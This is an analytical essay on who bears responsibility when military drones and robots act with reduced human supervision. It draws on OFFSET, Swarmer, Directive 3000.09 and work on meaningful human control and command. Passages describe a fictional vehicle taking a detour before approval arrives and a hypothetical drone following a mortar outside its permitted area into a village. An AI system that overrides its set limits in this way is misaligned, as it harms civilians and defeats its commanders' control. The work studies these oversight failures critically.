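A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not realised that anything is wrong. If the supply robots wait 3 minutes on average, the number one person can supervise falls from six to 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3. If the enemy then appears and the robots need new instructions after only 2 minutes alone, the number falls to 2/(2 + 3) + 1 = 1.4, which in practice means one robot.

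A commander who assigns six robots to one operator because the route is quiet will leave five of them without proper supervision if fighting starts. If those five then do harm, the commander is more responsible than the operator, having set the number for quiet conditions.

Cummings and Mitchell tested their correction on 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy air defences. The experiment used four versions of the software, from a plain table of times to a version that armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Drones waited 35 seconds on average when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. Including these waits cut the estimated number of drones per operator by 36 percent for the version that fired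 automatically and by up to 67 percent for the others.

More help from the software did not always shorten the waits. One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them, but people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other tasks. Long waits are still a problem whenever a human is on the loop, because a person can stop a machine only after noticing what it is about to do. The experiment used a coloured box on the screen to warn of each shot. Without such a warning, a 30-second veto would be of little use to someone who takes four minutes to notice a problem.

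### When approvals form a queue

Armed robots with a human in the loop need approvals as well as help. Suppose one operator supervises eight of them, and each requests permission to fire once every 4 minutes, for a total of 2 requests a minute. If the operator needs 45 seconds to look at the target, check for civilians and friendly troops, and decide, then each minute brings 90 seconds of work, 1.5 times what the operator can do.

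If the robots keep sending requests at that rate, 60 will have arrived after half an hour and the operator will have handled 40. The next request will wait 15 minutes while the operator handles the remaining 20.

An operator who could only just keep up with the machines would be too busy to supervise them well. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. A commander can reduce the load in several ways, and each affects responsibility differently.

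| Choice | Arrangement (invented figures) | Share of each operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer machines | One operator keeps three robots | 56% |
| More reviewers | Three operators share the requests from all eight | 50% |
| Delay | Each robot stops until it gets an answer, at best every 6 minutes | 100% |
| Group approval | One 90-second decision covers four requests | 75% |
| Less checking | The operator spends 21 seconds on each request | 70% |

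With three robots, the operator can look at each target properly and fairly be held responsible for each approval. But if all three send requests at the same time, the last will wait a minute and a half. The commander loses the use of the other five robots unless someone else can supervise them, and may have to explain to the infantry why they had less covering fire.

Adding reviewers can keep all eight robots in use with the same care, but it reduces the unit's saving in personnel. The reviewers also need a way to share what they know. If one reviewer sees a family enter a house and another receives the next request to fire at it, the second could approve a wrongful attack even after checking everything on their own screen. The officer who organised the reviewers would then share responsibility for the failure to pass on that information.

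Letting requests wait preserves every check but makes each one less reliable, because the target may have moved or a civilian may have walked into view in the meantime. The operator has to look again, which takes more time. Soldiers may also be hurt while a robot waits for permission to cover them. The commander who accepted the delay is mainly responsible for that harm, since the operator is working as fast as careful checking allows.

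With group approval, an operator might approve fire at any armed person in a particular trench for the next five minutes, rather than approving each target separately. The operator can answer for choosing that trench and time limit, but the software now picks out each person, so some responsibility moves to whoever configured and tested it. Group approval is easier to defend for a trench that only soldiers use than for a village street.

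Less checking is the choice an army is most likely to make by accident, because an overloaded operator may speed up. An operator with 21 seconds per request is more likely to accept the machine's suggestion without adequate checking, a tendency known as automation bias. If the target turns out to be a civilian, the log will contain a human approval, but the person who gave it will have had less than half the time needed for a proper check. A fair inquiry would look first at the officer who assigned that person eight robots.

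### OFFSET's hundred robots

OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested groups of small drones and wheeled robots at US Army sites built to look like towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) firmly conclude that one person can. They measured the workload of two "swarm commanders" during the programme's final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

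The commander worked in a room with no view of the robots, wearing a virtual-reality headset that displayed a model of the town. The team had written a mission plan beforehand. The commander launched it in stages and could also issue "tactics", such as surveying the outside of a building. Software then picked suitable robots nearby, planned their routes and replaced drones whose batteries were low. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it. She says no one could physically drive that many vehicles.

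Commanding robots in groups explains how OFFSET could reach a hundred robots when the fan-out formula gives six in the example above. The formula applies to independent machines that each need their own help. On one shift, a commander launched drones in groups of seven. If a whole group can be left for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, one person can run six groups, or 42 drones. The advantage disappears when the commander has to handle robots one at a time, and both commanders said that picking individual vehicles increased their workload.

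Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, along with room noise. Software used these measurements to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale that went up to 100, where 60 or more meant overload. Over 12 shifts, about 3 percent of usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were in the overload range.

That average includes some much harder periods. On 16 November, when important visitors were watching, the team tried to launch all 91 of its physical vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving. In the first 35 minutes, 16 percent of the estimates were overloads. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the data network kept failing and the commander was struggling to get 30 simulated vehicles to work. If an army sets the number of robots per person by what someone can manage on a good day,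 that person will have little spare capacity when equipment fails.

Failures also made it harder for the commanders to know what their orders would do. One recalled giving orders when the robots' reported positions were at least 30 seconds out of date, and said, "We were flying blind." On another shift, the same commander had to launch only simulated drones from a display that also showed real ones. Picking a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew nearby.

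The trial has several limits. Both commanders had worked on the system since 2017 and used it for several hours every week, so a newly trained soldier might do worse. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team estimated visual workload from a model of a different task, in which one person supervised one aircraft. One commander thought visual work contributed most to total workload.

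The figure of 100 also needs explanation. On the visitors' day, the commander sent out 103 different vehicles over the whole shift. There were only 91 physical vehicles, so at least 12 of those sent out must have been simulated. The largest shift had 140 physical vehicles ready to launch, but two commanders shared them.

The most important limit for responsibility is that the robots recognised targets from printed tags. DARPA put up the tags to represent enemies, civilians and bombs, and the software looked up each one in a table. Nobody had to judge from a poor picture whether a man was holding a rifle or trying to surrender. Adams and colleagues accept that more recognition errors could increase the commander's workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the connection was limited. OFFSET is therefore good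 evidence that one expert can give tasks to about a hundred robots, but very weak evidence that one person can approve their attacks.

The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for accidents and ran the software that passed orders to the robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five human roles, including a swarm commander, a swarm operator and an engineer who looked after the swarm's health. That team's commander set the objectives and revised the plan but did not directly command the swarm. An inquiry into an accident there would need to distinguish the person who chose the plan from the people who carried it out.

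The number of robots one person supervises can also change during a mission, because robots break down and others arrive to replace them. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such changes online with 34 people in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. Each person watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones, reported the colour of the one that disappeared, and rated the mental effort. When the number of drones fell by two between clips, people generally found the task at least as hard as when the group had stayed at the smaller size, as if some strain from the previous clip remained. Accuracy stayed about the same after small changes in number, but it fell when the number rose by eight.

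The result gives a unit reason to be careful about handing an operator eight more robots mid-mission, for example after a colleague has been wounded, although watching coloured drones at home is very different from supervising robots under fire. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set one maximum for all tasks.

### Swarmer's crew of three

Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer lets several drones carry out an attack together. Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on its use, including a night attack by three drones on a Russian position. The crew consists of a planner, a navigator and an operator. The operator marks a search area and orders the drones to attack once they have located the target. One drone searches the area, and its software identifies the target and plots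 a route. The others, large quadcopters that can each drop 25 small bombs or grenades along a trench, then attack, and the software times the release of their bombs. If a battery runs low, the software adjusts the plan.

It is unclear from the account when the operator orders the attack. If the operator looks at the target before ordering the strike, there is a human in the loop, although the software controls the moment of release. If the operator gives the order before the search, he or she has approved an attack on whatever the software identifies in that area. Kryzhanivska (2025), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, reports that Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said operators "set the target and the drones do the rest". She adds that, according to the developers, the human operator still makes the decision to strike. Both arrangements could fit that description. After a wrongful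 strike, an investigator would want to know whether the operator gave the order before or after the software identified the target.

Both Swarmer and a Ukrainian officer who uses its software report that it cut crew size from nine people to three. The officer said his unit had used it more than 100 times, typically with three drones. Other units had launched up to eight drones together, and tests had reached 25. Swarmer was preparing a test with 100 drones.

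Kupriienko told Defense One (*This Ukrainian startup has re-invented drone swarming*) that Ukrainians had carried out more than 70,000 operations with the software, a figure that comes only from the company. It would take 700 units carrying out 100 operations each to reach that total, so Kupriienko and the officer may be counting different things. Kryzhanivska found that some defence publications described the technology as still in testing and others as in regular use.

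Even if the cut from nine people to three is accurate, the gain is modest. With three drones, the crew goes from three people per drone to one. With eight drones, the same three people would have about 2.7 drones each. The operator who orders the attack has a wider span of control, however, because one order covers the whole group.

Those three people now answer for a mission that used to involve nine, but they do not make all the decisions the nine made. A pilot who releases a bomb by hand can hold it back if someone unexpected walks into the trench. With Swarmer's software, the timing depends partly on engineers who have never seen that trench. Cherevko also mentions a fault in which the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. An operator could hardly have prevented this, so the engineers would be the first people to ask about it.

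### One operator, many platforms

Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher, argues in RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* that the word "swarm" misrepresents current technology. In the technical sense, a swarm is a group of drones with collective intelligence that reacts to new situations by itself. Armies mostly have one operator using software to run several platforms. Tollast writes that swarms have appeared in live-fire trials but that nobody has used them on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. That is hard to reconcile with Kupriienko's figure of 70,000 swarm operations, though the figure may include many missions with a single drone.

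Tollast doesn't think armies should wait for true swarms. One operator with a mission-planning app can direct tens of long-range drones, and the software can make a drone change course or return when it meets jamming. He cites a 2007 study that predicted one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect automation, and says 100 is possible today. Both numbers could be right for different work. One person can plan routes for a hundred drones but could not examine a hundred targets in the few minutes before the drones strike.

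The distinction also affects how easily an investigator can trace a strike back to a particular order. This is easier when one operator gives each platform its own task than when the machines divide the work among themselves. Kupriienko says that drones using Swarmer's software can exchange targets and choose the appropriate payload, so an operator may know that the group will attack a trench without knowing which drone will hit which part of it or what payload it will use. The operator can still answer for choosing the trench. But if a drone drops the wrong bomb on a dugout where soldiers are surrendering, investigators will need more than the operator's order to find out why.

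## Dividing decisions between commander, operator and machine

A single strike requires at least eight decisions. Suppose a company commander wants to stop a mortar from shelling a supply road and gives the job to a crew with three drones, one to search and two to drop bombs. Like the crews that use Swarmer's software, this one has a planner, a navigator and an operator. Before launch, someone must decide why to attack, where to search, for how long, and what counts as a target. After launch, a person or the software must decide whether the object on the screen is the mortar, when to attack it, whether to release the bombs, and whether to call the attack off.

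### One strike, eight decisions

The table shows who makes each of the eight decisions. Under remote control, the operator flies the drones one at a time. The navigator looks after routes and makes none of the eight decisions.

| Decision | Remote control | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Commander | Commander | Commander |
| Area | Commander | Commander; planner enters the boundary | Commander; planner enters the boundary |
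| Duration | Operator, while the batteries last | Commander sets a limit | Commander sets a limit |
| Target type | Commander | Commander, from the types the software can recognise | Commander, from the types the software can recognise |
| Identification | Operator | Software proposes, operator confirms | Software |
| Timing | Operator | Software, after approval | Software |
| Firing | Operator | Operator approves, software releases | Software, unless the operator stops it |
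| Calling off | Operator | Operator, until release | Operator, if he or she notices in time |

The operator makes five of the eight decisions under remote control but only one when on the loop, and that decision depends on noticing a mistake in time. By setting limits in advance, the commander now decides much of what the operator used to decide at the moment of firing. Engineers decide the rest when they train the software to recognise a mortar.

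The limits therefore matter much more than they did. Suppose that someone walks along a farm track in the search area every 40 minutes on average, and that the software mistakes one walker in 50 for a member of the mortar crew. An average of 0.75 people will pass during a 30-minute search and 4.5 during a three-hour search, so the software will wrongly select someone in about 1.5 of every 100 shorter missions and 9 of every 100 longer ones. An operator flying by hand might see that the walker is carrying a hoe. With a human on the loop, a commander who allows three hours instead of 30 minutes has made a wrongful attack six times as likely before anyone has seen the track.

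In Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the Ukrainian defence industry, a developer named only as Serhii compares this kind of mission to what NATO calls a "kill box". A commander might send ten drones to find and hit tanks or jamming equipment in a set area. Whoever assigns the task remains responsible for making sure there are no civilians there, as they would be for a Grad rocket attack. Serhii says the aim is to spare the operator from micromanagement without removing responsibility.

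The comparison with rockets is only partly right. Rockets land soon after launch, so a check for civilians just before launch is usually still valid when the rockets hit. Drones can keep searching after the check is out of date. The commander also needs to know how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank, which is not a problem with rockets. Serhii says his team tries to trace every error in testing to its cause. Unless the results reach the officers who draw the boxes, those officers will be responsible for risks they cannot judge.

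Ukrainian systems mostly fall short of the autonomy in the table's last column. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that they typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. Cherevko did not make clear whether Swarmer's operators order an attack before or after the software finds a target. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they authorise it afterwards, and that the drones then determine which of them will attack and when. That would put a human in the loop, but soldiers in a trench may still surrender after the operator approves the attack and before the bomb drops.

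### Whether setting limits counts as control

A commander who set the limits for an attack an hour ago may now be busy with something else. Whether the commander still has "meaningful human control" of the attack depends on how that term is defined. Many governments and campaigners adopted it before anyone had a detailed theory of what it required.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person in the loop may have no real control. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on has too little information to influence what matters. Another may have plenty of information but misjudge what the system can do, or be unable to respond properly under stress. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Blaming someone who lacked these would be unfair and, they expect, hard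 for courts to do.

Their theory adapts an idea called guidance control, which the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza developed to explain when people are responsible for everyday actions. Roughly, people control what they do if the process that produces their actions responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend that process to include machines. On this view, handing a decision to a machine does not in itself end human responsibility, provided that the whole arrangement of people and machines meets two conditions:

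- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that this person must understand the system's capabilities and be in a suitable position to take moral responsibility.

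*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) illustrates tracking with the example of an archer. An expert archer who waits for a lull in the wind controls the shot. If the arrow has stabilisers that steer it back to its programmed path, no human controls it in flight, though it still does what the archer intended. If a child then runs in front of the target and the stabilised arrow keeps to its path, it no longer tracks the archer's reasons, because the archer would not want to hit the child. An ordinary arrow would hit the child too, but it is in the air for only a moment, while drones that search for three hours leave much more time for the situation to change.

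In the mortar strike, the drones meet the tracking condition only if they stay inside the search area and also hold off when the mortar crew surrenders or a family approaches. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* warns that a system can follow its immediate instructions perfectly and still miss the deeper reasons behind them. If the mortar is under the only bridge on the supply road, drones that bomb it there will have obeyed their instructions but closed the road they were meant to protect. The commander's reasons also have to be good ones. If the commander wants revenge on a village, drones that faithfully serve that wish are not under meaningful human control.

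The tracing condition is meant to keep someone answerable, but an army could satisfy it too easily. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that the theory is meant for systems involving many people, and that its conditions need to hold for only some of them. Suppose an engineer knows that the software sometimes mistakes hoes for mortar tubes, and the commander knows that farmers use the track. Each has half the information needed to prevent the death, so an investigator could trace the strike to either of them without finding anyone who understood the danger. Tracing keeps someone answerable only if that person had both pieces of information and the power to stop the mission.

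The two conditions are also hard to turn into a specification. *Meaningful human control* (2021) calls them high-level design requirements and notes that nobody had yet described the general properties a system needs to meet them in different settings. An engineer can test whether a drone stays inside a boundary, but to test whether it responds to the right moral reasons, someone must first decide what those reasons are, probably in hundreds of different situations.

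### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think that control is the wrong standard for more autonomous systems. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) define control as direct oversight of a system's actions, with the power to intervene. This needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. It also slows the machine to its supervisor's speed, so the researchers find it paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then limit them this way. They add that armies assign responsibility through command, and note that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

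Their objection counts against the idea that someone must watch constantly. It is much weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose conditions do not require a live link. Drones that reliably hold fire when soldiers surrender could meet the tracking condition without radio contact.

Hepworth and colleagues want to treat the machine as a subordinate under mission command, in which a commander states the intent and the subordinate chooses the means. Suppose a captain tells a lieutenant to take a bridge by dawn so the battalion can cross the river. The lieutenant finds the bridge mined and secures a nearby ford instead. This departs from the order but serves its purpose, and the captain should be pleased. The Prussian army developed mission command in the nineteenth century, when armies had grown too large and fast for commanders to direct in detail.

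Armies do not always practise mission command, even with people. For *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell interviewed 17 serving Australian officers, one of whom told them that "mission command and micromanagement tend to go hand-in-hand". Video feeds let a general watch a platoon and interfere. A machine subordinate should therefore be compared with a lieutenant whose superiors may well be watching closely.

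In 2020, the security researcher Robert Bunker considered which principles of mission command an armed robot could meet. He thought it could accept risk but could not take part in mutual trust. On shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative, he answered both yes and no. Hepworth and colleagues agree with him on risk and trust but answer yes on the other four.

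They are probably right about simple orders and stated limits, which software can already follow. Their answer is harder to accept on understanding, by which they mean a working model of the mission, its limits and the commander's intent. They report that researchers have measured only how well people understand machines, and that nobody has properly defined the machine's understanding, let alone measured it. A commander can ask a lieutenant "What will you do if the bridge is mined?" and judge a good deal from the answer, but a correct answer from a machine is weaker evidence that it will cope with the next surprise.

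People can also misread what a machine does. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training steers it towards a familiar beacon. The soldiers might think it had grown fond of him. The behaviour is harmless until the sergeant has to crawl somewhere quietly, when a large vehicle following him could give away his position.

A commander can become confident that drones will work, but the drones cannot trust the commander back. This matters because soldiers' trust rests partly on loyalty and honesty as well as competence. Neads and colleagues report that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive each other. On one British exercise, a digital map showed some friendly units in out-of-date positions, and the staff soon went back to paper. Trust can also be too low for delegation to work. Breaking Defense's *Let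 Your Robots Off The Leash* (2020) describes American experiments in which soldiers tried to micromanage their drones and ground robots, which slowed their reactions and restricted their tactics. The U.S. Army's *Army Futures leveraging mission command for effective Soldier, robot teams* describes a programme meant to let soldiers spend less attention on operating robots.

A machine can calculate risk, often better than a tired officer can, but accepting a risk also means being ready to answer for it if things go badly. Bunker and Hepworth and colleagues all say that a machine can accept risk, yet AUSA, the Association of the U.S. Army, which published Bunker's paper, quotes his remark that machines do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". If the drones attack with a 5 percent chance of hitting civilians, the person who set 5 percent as the limit has accepted the risk, because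 the drones only compared the estimated chance with that limit.

Initiative is the hardest principle to apply. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional story about an unmanned ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes, from fast and exposed to slow and hidden. The commander picks the middle one and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. If a detour adds more than 5 percent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the way, and the detour around it would add 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first, so the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the report when the vehicle is partway round and approves the detour, and the soldier reaches hospital.

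The first half of the story is a good model for keeping a commander answerable. The commander sees the options, knows the drawbacks of each, chooses one and sets clear conditions. The second half is less reassuring, because the order told the vehicle to notify the commander at 5 percent, not to wait for permission, yet Hepworth and colleagues describe the detour as going beyond an allowable limit. If the soldier had died, an investigator would want to know whether 5 percent was a limit or only the point at which the vehicle had to notify the commander. The approval does not settle this, because the vehicle was already on the detour when it came. The story is also not evidence that a machine is capable of disciplined initiative, since its writers decided what the vehicle would do and that the patient would survive.

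The same reasoning becomes dangerous when applied to the mortar strike. Suppose the drones lose their link and the mortar moves 200 metres outside the search area, into a village. The commander's purpose was to silence the mortar, so a machine that puts purpose above limits might follow the mortar and attack. The commander could approve the attack only after the bombs had fallen. The 5 percent limit mainly served the mission, but the boundary around the search area also protects the villagers. A machine might reasonably have some freedom to stretch a time limit on a road, but it should have none to cross the boundary of an attack.

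Hepworth and colleagues also doubt that there is a responsibility gap. Before any machine goes into action, a series of people have decided to design, buy, approve and deploy it, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Each person in that chain has role responsibility, but it doesn't follow that any of them is morally responsible for a death. They may all have done their jobs reasonably well while nobody knew enough to prevent it. Hepworth and colleagues want accountability to rest on controls across the whole team rather than on one person's power to intervene. Those controls may well prevent mistakes, but after a killing the relatives will want to know which member of the team could have prevented it, and naming the whole team does little to answer them.

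Under their model, the commander remains answerable when he or she understood the limits and the machine stayed within them. When the machine exceeds them, the commander may be answerable only in name. Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023), which introduced the term, proposes making the limits firmer with "advance control directives", inspired by the documents in which patients state beforehand what medical treatment they would accept. The commander would specify before launch what the drones may do in various situations. For the mortar, the commander might instruct them to return if the link fails and not to follow the mortar out of the area. The directive would also record what the commander decided before anyone knew how the mission would end.

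### Humans as handlers

Meaningful human command moves discretion up to the officer who states the intent. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, would return much of it to the person who works with the machine. He compares autonomous systems to military dogs. Nobody can see inside a dog's mind, and the dog may disobey, but armies still use dogs because their handlers know them well. Wood thinks people should likewise act as "handlers" of AI systems rather than as users.

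He points out that training affects how an animal does a task as well as whether it can. When told to fetch, a Labrador trained for hunting will bolt after the object with little regard for obstacles, while one trained as a guide dog will first make sure its owner is safe. Two drones of the same make could differ similarly if engineers had trained one to strike quickly and the other to avoid civilians. Someone who encountered them only after training might not know which was which.

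Wood therefore wants handlers involved from the training stage. They should learn what data the system trains on, watch it make mistakes and try to trick it into making more. They should go with it on operations, help technicians find faults afterwards and have some say in any retraining. Under this proposal, an officer may give a handler a task, but the handler must judge whether using the system for it would be lawful, and must halt a strike if the danger to civilians is too great. In return, the handler is responsible for what the system does, as a dog handler is responsible for a dog once its muzzle is off.

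In the mortar strike, this adds a ninth decision, whether to use the software at all. The operator might know from training that it confuses farm tools with weapons in poor light, and refuse to launch at dusk. The commander, who has never worked with it, could hardly know this. Wood is more specific than Hepworth and colleagues about what the responsible person needs to know, and he gives that person the authority to refuse. That makes his handler a good candidate to answer for the strike.

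Wood accepts that the comparison with dogs has limits. If one dog panics, the others may be fine, but a fault in networked software can spread to many machines. A dog's mistake usually has an immediate cause, such as fear, while a mistake by an AI system may point to a wider failing, perhaps in data that an enemy has tampered with. A software update can also put a new fault into every copy and make the system behave like a different one, so a handler's long experience with the earlier version does not prepare them for the fault.

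Attachment to robots can also be a problem. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot, even though such robots are meant to keep soldiers out of danger. He suggests pairing handlers with a particular AI program and loading it into replaceable machines. That would also suit short-lived ground robots like those near Kupiansk. But when hundreds of crews use the same company's software, very few can help train it.

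Wood prefers familiarity to technical explanation, and wants handlers to have reliable gut feelings about when a system is about to go wrong. Those feelings could plausibly be reliable in places that resemble the training ground. In a new place the handler may feel confident for no good reason, and Wood himself says that new surroundings will always be difficult for AI systems. He also goes too far in saying that the handler simply is responsible for what the system does. Holding handlers responsible is fair if they have worked with the current version for months and can refuse a mission without punishment. Calling a conscript a handler does little to justify holding him responsible for software he first saw the day before he had to take it into battle.

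### Machines that direct soldiers

Control, command and handling all assume that people direct machines. In *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke predict that machines will often direct people. Paul Scharre had described teams of soldiers and robots as centaurs, with a human head on an animal's body. Sparrow and Henschke expect more teams to resemble minotaurs, with a bull's head on a human body, because software will choose targets and set goals while people do the physical work.

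One argument is that software has improved much faster at planning and recognising targets than robots have at crossing mud, clearing buildings or loading guns. Algorithms already direct workers in Amazon's warehouses to the items they need to collect. An artillery crew could work similarly, loading and moving a gun while a computer allocates its targets. The US Army has looked into adding automatic target detection and an AI "battlefield assistant" to an infantry headset.

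An assistant only gives advice, but Sparrow and Henschke think that the advice will come to have the force of orders. One reason is automation bias. Another is that the software may combine information from many sensors, including information the soldier cannot see, so a soldier who ignores its advice could put the whole squad at risk. They say that once the software is good enough, acting against its advice may be wrong.

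The evidence from Ukraine supports half of this prediction. Soldiers there still search cellars because ground robots cannot, but humans drive most of the robots and give the soldiers their orders. Soldiers' preferences may slow a shift to machine-directed teams. Hepworth and colleagues cite a survey by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams directed by humans than by machines. An army losing to faster opponents might give those preferences little weight.

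Sparrow and Henschke see a strong moral case for minotaurs. Software that tracks everyone's position could keep soldiers from shooting their own side, and finding the enemy sooner would save soldiers' lives. They consider the Kantian objection that a machine cannot respect people and so treats them merely as tools, and the objection that a machine's power over soldiers is arbitrary because it cannot give and take reasons as people do. They reply that human officers also send soldiers to their deaths for larger purposes, and that soldiers arguably accept this when they enlist. Even so, they find it hard to dismiss the sense that something is wrong with letting a machine do this.

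When a machine sends soldiers to their deaths, their parents may want to know whom to blame. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the law will hold a human further up the chain of command responsible, whether or not that settles the moral question. That human could be an officer who had no part in the decision and could not have foreseen it, in which case the parents still would not know who was at fault.

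Machine direction also complicates a soldier's duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Suppose a headset marks a man in a farmyard as an armed threat, and the soldier wearing it can see only that the man is holding something long. If a sergeant ordered the shot, the soldier could ask what the sergeant had seen, and the sergeant would have to answer for the order, but the headset only displays a red outline. Because the outline is officially advice, a soldier who shoots a farmer cannot easily claim to have been following orders. But if the soldier holds fire and the man kills a comrade, an inquiry will ask why the soldier ignored a system that is usually right. Similarly, some of the Australian officers whom Neads and colleagues interviewed worried that officers might not dare to override a computer, for fear of being unable to justify it in court.

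The duty to refuse unlawful orders still works when a soldier can see that an attack would be wrong. If a man in the soldier's sights raises his hands to surrender, the soldier must hold fire whatever the headset displays. The duty works much less well when software divides an attack into small tasks. "Carry twelve shells to the second gun" is a lawful instruction even if the shells will be fired at a hospital, and the soldier carrying them has no reason to refuse. Gun crews have always had this problem, but their orders came from an officer who was supposed to know the target and also had a duty to refuse. If software chooses the target and issues every task, no one may know enough to refuse.

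Armies could design their systems to avoid some of this. Neads and colleagues suggest that software might provide information rather than options. The headset could then report a man with a long object 80 metres away and leave the soldier to judge whether he is a threat. Sparrow and Henschke hope that human officers would command any AI squad leader. The duty to refuse would survive only if such an officer saw the target before the gun crew fired, adopted the order as his or her own, and was within reach when a soldier wanted to ask why.

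## Approving a system before it is used

In the mortar strike, the drones' software mistakes one passer-by in 50 for a member of the mortar crew. The people who specified the software, tested it and approved it for army use accepted that error rate, perhaps a year before the strike. The commander and the operator did not choose it. As engineers fix more of a machine's behaviour in advance, more of the duties a machine gunner once had pass to the people who specify, test and approve the machine.

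The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), describes in unusual public detail who must approve a weapon with autonomous functions. The table follows one weapon through seven approvals, mostly based on U.S. practice.

| Approval | Who signs | What that person can know | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The service that wants the weapon | Intended targets and conditions, but not how the finished software will behave | Written requirements |
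| Testing | Test officials | Error rates in the conditions they tried | Trial data and reports |
| Legal review | Government or military lawyers | The design, the intended use and the test results | A legal opinion, usually confidential |
| Senior review | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Mostly what the earlier reports contain | An approval or a waiver |
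| Operator training | The service that trains the operators | How operators performed in training | Certificates |
| Rules of engagement | Senior commanders, under political direction | The military and political situation, but often little about the software | Orders, usually secret |
| Review after changes | Testers, and the senior officials again if the change is substantial | How the new version differs from the old one | Version history and new test results |

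### Specification and testing

A specification has to turn "don't attack farmers" into something a tester can measure, such as no more than one wrong selection for every 50 civilians who walk past in daylight. The directive requires designers to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". So someone has to decide how many such attacks are acceptable. If the specification covers only daylight and the drone kills a farmer at dusk, the specification's author is more responsible than the tester who followed it.

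In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the ten projects said the requirements for their project did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The guidelines are only a memo, so an official who ignores them may not be breaking any rule.

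Testers then have to show that the finished software meets the specification. If they send 149 people carrying hoes past the drone and it ignores every one, they can be 95 percent confident that it makes fewer than one mistake in 50, because a drone that erred that often would have less than a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in the trial (0.98^149 ≈ 0.049). Showing with the same confidence that it errs less than once in 1,000 takes 2,995 passes without a mistake. At 20 passes a day, the first trial takes eight days and the second 150.

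Both results hold only for conditions like those on the test range. The directive requires realistic trials that include the enemy's likely countermeasures, but an enemy can invent new ones after the tester has signed off. A tester can fairly be held responsible for whether the trial was honest and well designed, but not for omitting smoke or snow that nobody had asked them to include.

### Legal review under Article 36

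Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article binds Britain and Ukraine. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the directive requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding.

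A shell filled with poison gas is easy to judge because it is unlawful wherever an army fires it. A drone that wrongly selects one passer-by in 50 is harder to judge, because its use might be lawful over trenches in an area that civilians left long ago and unlawful over a village. A careful lawyer would approve the drone with limits, and the commander would have to keep it within them. The approval does not make any particular attack lawful, so the commander still has to judge each one.

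The lawyer also depends on the testers. If their report puts the error rate at one in 50 when it is really one in ten, the lawyer may reason well and still approve an unlawful weapon. A lawyer who never asked whether the trials included any civilians would have a much weaker excuse. The protocol does not require states to publish these reviews, so a dead farmer's family would probably never learn what the lawyer had asked.

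### Directive 3000.09 and the senior review

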